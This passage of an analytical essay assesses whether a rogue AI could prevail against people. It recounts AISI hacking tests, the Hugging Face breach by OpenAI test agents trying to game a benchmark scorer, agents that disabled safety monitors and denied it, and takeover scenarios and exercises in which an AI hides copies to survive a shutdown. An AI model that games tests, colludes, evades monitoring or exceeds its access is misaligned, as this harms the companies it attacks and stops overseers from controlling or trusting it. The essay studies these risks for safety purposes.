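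AISI calls its results "a floor" because better software around the models, a larger budget or human guidance might improve their performance. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real companies. Help Net Security reports that he thinks it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. The test had no defenders, so it is a poor guide to how the models would do against a competent opponent, though many real organisations do not defend themselves competently.

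Other tests have found limits to what GPT-6 Astra can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a test that requires models to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra had a 39 per cent success rate on the challenges classed as hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class.

### How much opposition the AIs faced

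The AIs in these experiments met very different kinds of resistance.

| Test | Newest AI tested | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | People who kept inventing new tricks |
| Vending machine contest | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Other AIs, which could lie and cut prices |
| Diplomacy | CICERO | Six human rivals in each game |
| Persuasion trials | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and others | Nobody argued for the other side |
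| The Last Ones | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos 5 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Automated protection, with no security team |

AI agents have made their clearest progress in tests where nobody opposed them. By December 2026, models routinely completed simulated technical attacks that none could complete at the start of the year, at a price many individuals could afford. A shortage of money therefore limits an AI's ability to carry out such attacks less than it did a year earlier. AI also has a well-established advantage in brief text conversations, at least with strangers who have agreed to talk.

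The agents' clearest remaining weakness is dealing with people who act in bad faith, though the evidence comes mainly from Claudius in 2025, several generations of models ago. Opus 5's success at deceiving its rivals suggests that newer models understand dishonesty better. It doesn't show that they would recognise a determined human liar, because making a false promise is easier than detecting one.

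A rogue AI would have to earn money, recruit helpers and take over computers while people were searching for it, and none of these experiments tested all of that at once. A mistake in one task could ruin the others. For example, a helper who went to the police might reveal which computers the AI was using. The separate scores therefore can't simply be added together, and they probably overestimate how well an AI would do against a coordinated response.

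They could also underestimate it, because an AI may get its strategic judgement from someone else. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. An experienced criminal working with one would know when to distrust an offer and when to stop, while the model did the technical work. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's abilities during 2027, and a criminal could then run one without the developer's permission or supervision.

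## What happened when AI agents attacked real systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the simulated networks in AISI's experiments, Hugging Face had a security team. The team eventually kept the agents out, partly because of the agents' own mistakes and some luck.

### How a test became an attack

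OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agent proves that it got in by retrieving a "flag", a short piece of data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure how capable the models were. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

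Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any model. Agents given such tasks rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

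The agents organised themselves quickly. One sent hundreds of assignments to the others. They developed rules for claiming a job, putting it on hold or vetoing it. They also began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. The rules did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied in time.

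On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, a Saturday, it got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data. Hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to help, and about 700 joined the attack. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after first running their own commands on its systems. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

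### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat. Its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), suggests that they expected to find the benchmark's solutions on the company's site. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly looking for information about how OpenAI would score their work. The researchers had an AI examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely, and the two motives overlap.

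Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag (the answer) for any task. But they inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would examine a record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI had no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

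Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a judge that did not exist, and they broke into another company partly to learn more about the judge. They had plenty of resources, because OpenAI was paying for the computers, some agents could run for days, and they had hundreds of allies. But they lacked an accurate idea of what they were facing, which is part of strategic skill.

They had some excuse, since their belief was hard to test. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others whether the flag had worked. Some agents volunteered to set traps that would send information about the scorer to the message board after they stopped running. Others risked ruining their own tasks to test a theory. One trap revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but the agents still did not learn that their main assumption was wrong. An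 AI planning a takeover could face a similar problem, because it might be unable to test the most important step without carrying it out.

OpenAI says the group of agents "successfully completed its objectives", which is true of getting into Hugging Face. But most of the agents had joined to trick the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July the group had no general way to do so. The break-in produced little that helped with this, and by 14 July many of the agents had stopped running.

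### Who stopped them

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' AI had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents shut them down, but they do not know what. The attack had already lost these coordinators when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Some of those agents did not realise what had happened. One got an error message, decided that the service was probably overloaded, and waited for it to recover. A human attacker who lost access would at least suspect that somebody had noticed the intrusion.

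Hugging Face also used AI in its defence. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system for sorting security alerts first flagged the attack. Staff then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. They first tried leading commercial models, but these refused to process the attackers' commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines.

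This supports Barak and Edelman's point that an AI's opponents will have AI tools too. But the defenders' first choice of tool failed, and a less well-equipped company might have had no substitute ready. OpenAI had also removed the safeguards that might have stopped the attackers.

OpenAI took longer to understand what its agents were doing, although it had several opportunities to notice.

| Date | What the agents did | How people responded |
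|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through the package store | An OpenAI team noticed some of the activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package store and probed the network | Staff traced an alert to the test but let it continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package store | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
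| 16–17 July | Still had access to parts of OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of more of OpenAI's systems | OpenAI stopped the test and linked its agents to the attack |

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed its role the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

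The agents had been able to reach the internet since 8 July, so an AI that wanted to escape would have had about twelve days to try. The agents showed poor judgement but were not caught straight away, because the people responsible for them were not looking for this kind of behaviour.

Stopping one group of agents did not remove everything it had gained. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a secret key and some code that the first group had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. They did not have to repeat all of the first group's work or communicate with it. A failed attempt can therefore help the next one unless people find and remove what it leaves behind.

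### Whether the agents had gone rogue

Many news reports called the agents "rogue", and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) uses the same word for later cases. Willison, who has studied the attack, instead calls it "accidental". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious while it mapped out what it could do.

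A rogue AI escapes human control and acts on its own goals. The agents escaped OpenAI's control for several days, but they were still trying to pass a test OpenAI had set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks, which seems more accurate than "rogue" or "accidental".

OpenAI did not intend an attack, but calling it "accidental" is misleading about the agents, because many of them recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another proposed using an email account the agents had got into to ask a researcher for access to a dataset, and a third vetoed the plan as unethical. But such objections rarely limited what the agents did. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of bounds but that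 it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

None of the agents is known to have warned a human. An AI search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered reporting what was happening, but all of them decided against it or saw no way to do it. This weakens titotal's argument that AIs would struggle to conspire because any member could gain by betraying the rest. These agents had little to gain from betrayal, since nobody had offered a reward for it and they had no obvious person to tell. Most were also copies of one model. AIs with different goals and a real offer of a reward from their developers might behave differently.

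The investigators also had to decide whom to trust. They could not read all the transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. They caught it making errors and judging the agents too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

OpenAI's own review suggests that some of the behaviour came from training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by using off-limits parts of the system, and the research model did this more as its training went on. It had also trained while agents were leaving one another notes in the package store. It had therefore practised some of the skills it later used against Hugging Face, and OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded it for them.

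The attack also depended on how the agents were set up. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same test if they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary users get. If the same reduction had applied in July, about seven agents would still have joined the attack instead of 700. A single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, so seven might have done some damage, though they could hardly have divided the work in the same way.

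These agents put a great deal of effort into deceiving an automated scorer and very little into deceiving people. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain some faked output, but only in small and obvious trials. An AI that wanted to take over would have needed to stay free, so it would have had a much stronger reason to hide from its developers and would probably have been harder to catch. It would also have needed to keep what it had taken after people began looking for it, which these agents did not manage to do at Hugging Face.

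### Other incidents

AISI's own tests produced a second set of cases that July. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on live systems across 10 of 122 runs. One agent pressured the maintainer of an open-source program to accept malicious code. It needed that particular person to do something harmful, whereas experiments have shown only that AI can shift strangers' opinions. The maintainer refused, and that was enough to stop that part of the agent's plan.

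Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April. In these cases, as at OpenAI, the agents escaped from test environments that people had set up, so they did not start out short of resources or needing to find computers to run on.

Reuters later revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, which the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI then introduced a system for reporting incidents and published six in September. In October it added four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but months had passed before it discovered or disclosed them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

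Also in October, two OpenAI agents working on internal coding jobs switched off or weakened tools for detecting misbehaviour, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*. One of them then denied it. OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents were avoiding supervision or following their instructions too eagerly. The monitoring stops working either way, although the reason matters for predicting what the agents will do next.

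The known incidents probably make AI agents look less competent than they are, because people are more likely to discover a clumsy attack than a careful one. If half of all attacks were clumsy, and people detected 90 per cent of the clumsy ones but only 10 per cent of the careful ones, then 90 per cent of the known attacks would be clumsy. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the cases that went unnoticed for months show that detection is far from complete. The most recent attacks may also still be undiscovered.

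The published accounts also have gaps. OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues investigated and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigators did not examine the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months for a single incident.

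### How people responded to the warnings

The events at OpenAI test the idea that a failed attack will make people take the danger seriously. The company received its first warnings weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but it missed some and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, staff knew that agents were using the package store as a message board but let the test continue. In early July, they found that agents had taken control of the store. Staff repaired the weakness and restarted the tests, but within about a day the agents had a new message board and another route to the internet.

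The staff had responded as they might to an ordinary software fault, by fixing the part that had failed. KataGo's developers similarly trained it to resist one attack, and it then lost to a variation. The message board was a warning, but OpenAI acknowledges that the people in charge of handling incidents did not understand its importance at the time.

The attack on Hugging Face had a much larger effect. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It removed the package store from its research environment and began work on better isolation, monitoring and training. In August it paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. It reportedly also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. Hugging Face changed its alarms so that a serious alert would reach someone within minutes on any day.

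These measures probably make it harder to repeat the same attack, but they are much milder than the government restrictions or bans that titotal predicted. NDTV reports that the incidents led to calls for tighter oversight in the United States and abroad, but that President Trump, advised by technology executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, urged the industry to police itself. In September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with him on internal controls and outside auditors, with no legal penalty for breaking it.

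This does not refute titotal. He was writing about AIs that try to take over and fail, and he drew his historical comparisons with events that killed people. The agents at Hugging Face killed nobody and were trying to cheat on a test. People can easily regard the incident as an embarrassing security failure at one company, especially when the company says it has found the causes and is fixing them. A series of more harmful attacks might still bring about the restrictions he expects.

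But the events fit Carlsmith's doubts about warning shots rather well. People recognised the problem, put a lot of effort into it and kept developing more capable systems, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

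## Takeover exercises, technical studies and expert forecasts

None of the AI agents that attacked real systems in 2026 was trying to take over the world. Researchers have studied takeover attempts by writing detailed stories about them and by asking officials and experts to act out how they would respond. These methods make people spell out what the AI has at each stage and what its opponents are doing in the meantime, but they can't show who would win.

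### An AI that avoids a fight

The best-known story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players talk through an invented crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

By September 2027 OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned, but it does not try to escape. OpenBrain will let Agent-4 design its successor as long as it seems obedient, and Agent-4 plans to make that successor loyal to itself.

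An older AI notices that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its network, as though Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. The safety team wants to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of managers and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, and would have voted to stop if two of the six had changed their minds.

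| Date in the story | What the AI has | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's daily work and its computer security | Keep using it after a few quick fixes |
| December 2027 | Its successor, Agent-5, advises senior officials and members of Congress | Give it more freedom, though they could probably still switch it off |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's computing power and begins to direct the building of robot factories | Accept almost all its recommendations |
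| 2029 | Agent-5 and its Chinese rival agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1 | Celebrate the agreement as the end of an arms race |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 runs a robot economy that covers much of the world | Die within hours when it releases biological weapons |

Agent-5 stops being weak in the months after the vote. In December 2027 it could perhaps attempt an open coup, but it judges this too risky and keeps giving good advice and trading favours. People then give it the resources and allies it lacks. *AI 2027* is therefore consistent with the claim that a weak AI would lose a fight, since Agent-5 might well lose one in December 2027 and avoids fighting until it is very unlikely to lose.

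Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics and strategy than a typical corporate lobbyist. That may be true of the lobbying, since many of the people it has to persuade already want to believe it is safe. But Agent-5 must also hide its aims from everyone around it for more than two years, which would be hard for a mediocre strategist. Agent-4 failed at this within weeks, and survived only because the committee gave it the benefit of the doubt.

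The story therefore depends heavily on how people behave. A newspaper publishes the safety team's warning, a fifth of Americans come to regard AI as the country's biggest problem, and European leaders demand a pause, yet fear of China keeps the system running. In the real case of July 2026, OpenAI stopped using the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face, but by then it had proof of an attack rather than just suspicious test results. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote an ending that starts from the same committee meeting but has OpenBrain slow down and humans stay in control.

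### Defenders with better technology

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects mainly to the last row of the table. He points out that in this story AI has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, while people's defences against a new disease have hardly improved. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors, air filters and ultraviolet lamps in buildings.

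A disease dies out if each infected person passes it on to fewer than one other on average. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected could reduce it threefold, and a general boost to the immune system could reduce it 1.5-fold, which multiply to an 18-fold reduction. Without any immunity in the population, a person with measles infects roughly 15 others, so an 18-fold reduction would bring this down to 0.8 and end the outbreak. But his full range is 10 to 20 times, and after a tenfold reduction each person with measles would still infect 1.5 others. An AI could also design something more infectious than measles. Equipment that continuously tests for unfamiliar viruses may be a more useful defence against the weapon in the story, because the plan requires the infection to reach almost everyone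 unnoticed.

Buterin hopes the AI would not start such a war if its attack had a good chance of partly failing, though he doesn't think humans would win cleanly. Suppose Consensus-1 already gets 90 per cent of what it wants by keeping the peace, and would get 100 per cent by winning a war and nothing by losing. It should then attack only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of winning. An AI in a strong position has more to lose than one facing deletion, so a modest defence may deter it.

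But by then Consensus-1 is running the economy and has captured the governments. Humans who deterred it from killing them would survive, but the AI would still be in control. To prevent the takeover, the defences would have to work in 2027 or 2028, when the AI relies mainly on persuasion and politics.

Buterin wants people to have their own AI systems, which would run on their devices, be loyal to them and warn them when another AI was manipulating them. Getting nearly everyone to use such systems quickly would be hard, so he suggests starting with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have the help of an adviser only slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

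He is also optimistic about computer security. An attacker with the only superhuman tool for finding bugs would have a great advantage, but if everyone had such tools, developers could find the bugs before releasing their software. He acknowledges that few experts are as hopeful as he is. Open-weight models already let anyone use some of AI's hacking ability to check their own systems.

All of this depends on three conditions. Local authorities must control physical security without being controlled by the leading AI, that AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not dominate public debate so completely that nobody wants to prepare. The argument from weakness assumes that the AI lacks the powers these conditions deny it. Buterin therefore treats the AI's weakness as something people have to maintain through their own choices. He also opposes the plan to build one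 dominant, well-behaved AI, because nobody could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned.

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025) replied the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He accepts that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story, and that a friendly AI of similar strength could foil any particular attack. But he objects that no such AI exists in the story. Nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal advisers that Buterin wants would be unreliable too. By the time an honest company could build a loyal AI, OpenBrain's AI might already be working to put that company out of business or get it regulated.

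Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that the defensive technology would also come from AI, and in this story the best AI systems are on the same side. If air filters or virus detectors threatened their plan, they could design bad ones. This would be worse than a shortage of defences, because people would believe they were protected.

Tom Davidson, another commenter, doubted that an AI could do this without giving itself away. He suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for its fifty best ideas for defending humanity, ask human experts for theirs, and look for good ideas the AI had left out. Kokotajlo thought that staff would disagree about what an omission meant. He compared their position to that of people outside OpenAI who don't want it to gain too much power. The company does little of what outside governance experts might recommend, yet nobody treats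 this as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden answered that pressure from nearly everyone would be much more effective than pressure from a few critics. Kokotajlo agreed that a company whose whole staff distrusted the AI would be in a different position.

They also disagreed about how far behind the defenders could safely be. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lag would be fatal, because a stronger AI might think of an attack that a weaker one had missed. Davidson considers six months tolerable, since factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build. The answer depends on the type of attack. The large gaps between successive models in AISI's tests suggest that six months could decide a conflict fought through software, but an AI that had to build a robot army would give the defenders time to catch up.

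Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a version of the story in which OpenBrain has two strong rivals only a month behind. Close rivals help humans only if at least one has built an AI that is on humans' side, and Kokotajlo expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to take a company more than three months. Without such an AI, several misaligned AIs might agree to divide the world among themselves. One commenter suggested that humans could outbid the other AIs by offering a single AI 80 per cent of the future's resources. Another replied that humans could not enforce the bargain once the AI no longer needed them.

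This argument is more about whether humans would have strong allies than about whether they could beat a weak AI. Kokotajlo says it may be all right for less powerful AIs to be misaligned, as long as the most powerful ones are aligned. He writes that by the end of his story, the AIs are "the superior player AND they have the better hand of cards".

### Switching everything off

In about 2025, an exercise based on *AI 2027* was held in Washington, with players who included former officials and well-known AI researchers. The AI went rogue conspicuously enough for everyone to see the danger. The players agreed to shut AI down across the world and unplug the servers, which the committee in the story would not do. Most of them still thought at the end that they had lost.

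The shutdown had taken several months, and a highly intelligent AI had used the time to hide copies of itself on a few ordinary computers. The players expected it to rebuild its strength by hacking, manipulating people or using some means they hadn't thought of. They had also switched off every other AI that might have helped them find or fight it.

Finding every copy is much harder than finding most of them. If an AI hides on 20 computers and searchers have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, they have only a 12 per cent chance of finding them all. Even at 99 per cent for each computer, they will miss at least one copy about 18 per cent of the time. (This assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently. In practice one discovery might lead to the rest.)

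A surviving copy of the AI would not necessarily mean that humans had been defeated. The AI in the exercise had lost nearly all its resources and could run only slowly on its remaining machines, and people had just learned to fear it. Cortés recovered from a similar disaster because a whole city was willing to fight beside him. This AI would need helpers too. The main reason to think it might find them without being reported is its great strategic skill, which the exercise assumed.

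The shutdown also shows a weakness in the idea that humans could use AI to match a misaligned AI's strategies. Once players no longer trusted any of their AI systems, they had to either keep running systems that might be working against them or lose ones that might have helped. They might have done better by isolating some older, weaker models in advance for use in an emergency.

### RAND's robot insurgency

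*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise by the American research organisation RAND that begins with an unexplained attack. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had two hours to advise the president. Fifty people took part in all, about a third of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

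In the first half, a huge cyberattack disrupts water and power systems, vehicles, drones and robots, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. Nobody knows what they want, and they don't communicate.

The players' advice in the first half depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could hardly prepare to fight China and share information with it at the same time. A rogue AI could benefit from this confusion without much strategic skill, because its victims already suspect one another. OpenAI was slow to recognise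 its own agents' work at Hugging Face even though no foreign government was an obvious suspect.

Once the players knew they were facing a rogue AI, they wanted to shut down the infected systems but did not know which systems were infected, whether the government could shut them down or what else would stop working. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Some wanted to ask the public to destroy dangerous robots, while others worried that people would smash machines needed for the recovery. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible by then.

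That pessimism is little evidence of whether an AI could get so far. Smith and colleagues decided in advance that the agents would spread across the world within a week, and the players could not prevent it. Nobody played the AI, so it could not make a foolish move for the players to exploit. The players also had to assume that infrastructure was about as vulnerable as it was at the time. The exercise ended with their recommendations and did not test whether these would work.

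Smith and colleagues use games to find out which questions matter when a problem is too new for data, and they do not present this exercise as a prediction. They ran it to learn what information, equipment and plans officials would wish they had, and it works well for that purpose. All four groups wanted a way to switch off selected systems, backups for critical infrastructure and a private channel to the Chinese government. A government could begin work on all three before any crisis. The groups also identified measures, such as better protection for military communications, that would help regardless of who had caused the crisis.

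Girven reports that RAND has run 52 sessions of its AI crisis exercises, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. More sessions give a better idea of how officials tend to react, but not much evidence about how well an AI would fight, because the scenario writer chooses its abilities. A human player also couldn't imitate a far better strategist, as the grandmaster example implies. A human can imitate an AI with ordinary or poor strategic skill, so role-play is probably more realistic for that case, and it would be useful to see how often such an AI lost.

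### Disasters that need no strategist

The technical study *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) lists six conditions for an AI to cause an existential catastrophe by acting on its own: capability, strategic competence, autonomy, access to important systems, the ability to persist, and weak safeguards. An AI can therefore be extremely capable and still lack the strategic competence that such a catastrophe requires.

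They describe a chain that leads from a dangerous process involving AI to a permanent loss:

1. The process has serious effects in the real world.
2. The effects spread widely.
3. Attempts to stop them fail.
4. Civilisation suffers a catastrophe.
5. Attempts to preserve or rebuild what matters fail.
6. Humanity dies out, or permanently loses its potential or its influence.

Each step needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, but if each of the six steps had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 1.6 per cent chance. At 80 per cent per step, the chance would be 26 per cent. With this many steps, moderate disagreement about each one can lead to large disagreement about the outcome.

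The argument from weakness applies mainly to the third step. An AI that can't foresee its opponents' response will struggle to defeat their attempts to stop it. But some routes to disaster don't need a skilful AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy. Someone who used AI to design a disease would supply the plan, the laboratory and the motive, so the AI's poor strategic judgement would hardly matter. Companies might also cause a disaster by rushing an unsafe system into use because a competitor was about to do the same.

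People could lose control without a crisis, and without any AI planning it, by delegating one decision after another until they no longer had the knowledge or institutions to take the decisions back. A government that lets software manage its budget, then its courts, then its appointments might find after thirty years that nobody remembers how to do the work. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone isn't a catastrophe, since people may keep the power to reverse it. The loss of control becomes permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain it.

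The study also proposes to compare AI's capability with society's capacity to control it:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here t is time, C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, C_control is people's combined ability to understand, monitor and stop them, and G is the gap between the two. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control. It also widens if the people responsible for an AI become worse at supervising it, so an AI with fixed abilities can become more dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that nobody has a common unit for measuring capability and control, so the formula only frames the question.

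### Why experts' forecasts differ

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive affect how much protection defenders can expect to have. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level general AI to arrive. Their median forecasts were somewhat later, and in July 2025 they moved one of their estimates a year and a half later. They also thought the changes they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower.

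Buterin expects a longer wait. He says his arguments become stronger as the wait lengthens, and Kokotajlo agrees. As an example of slower progress, Buterin cites a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite METR's finding that the doubling time fell to about four months from 2024. Over three years, task length would grow about 35-fold at the seven-month rate and 512-fold at the four-month rate. At the slower rate, a city would have much more time to install virus detectors before it faced an AI that could evade them.

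Experts also disagree about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, often about science and technology. They sorted the premises into five types: claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. Two people checked the results for thirty of the guests.

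The guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. These numbers reflect whom Fridman invited and how much they talked, so they don't measure expert opinion. The two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes, such as how quickly AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures, and seldom about present facts or whether human extinction would be bad.

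Two of the guests, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, illustrate the contrast. LeCun argues that each person's AI assistant will block attempts at manipulation much as a filter blocks spam. He adds that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, and that breakthroughs in AI will spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. His position is close to Buterin's and also assumes that the assistants stay loyal to their owners.

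Yampolskiy argues that even good defences will eventually fail. He thinks permanent control of a superintelligence would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, and that humanity would not get a second chance after an existential disaster. This standard is very demanding, since a bug need not be fatal and several layers of protection may catch what one layer misses. But his concern about time is reasonable. Keeping the total risk over a century below 1 per cent would require an average annual risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000.

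LeCun has the stronger argument about an AI with weak strategy or few resources, because people can usually recover from the failures of a system they can still stop. Yampolskiy is talking about AI that keeps learning and eventually rewrites itself, so the weakness would not last. The two men could agree that today's AI would lose and still give very different probabilities for the next hundred years.

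More discussion may not lead such people to agree. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project put small groups of opposing experts through months of structured debate about AI risk, but their views converged little. They also found that about a third of the guests' claims about causes were implicit, so people may argue without stating the assumption that divides them. For example, one guest might assume that a failed AI attack would lead to better defences, while another assumes that the next AI would learn from the failure.
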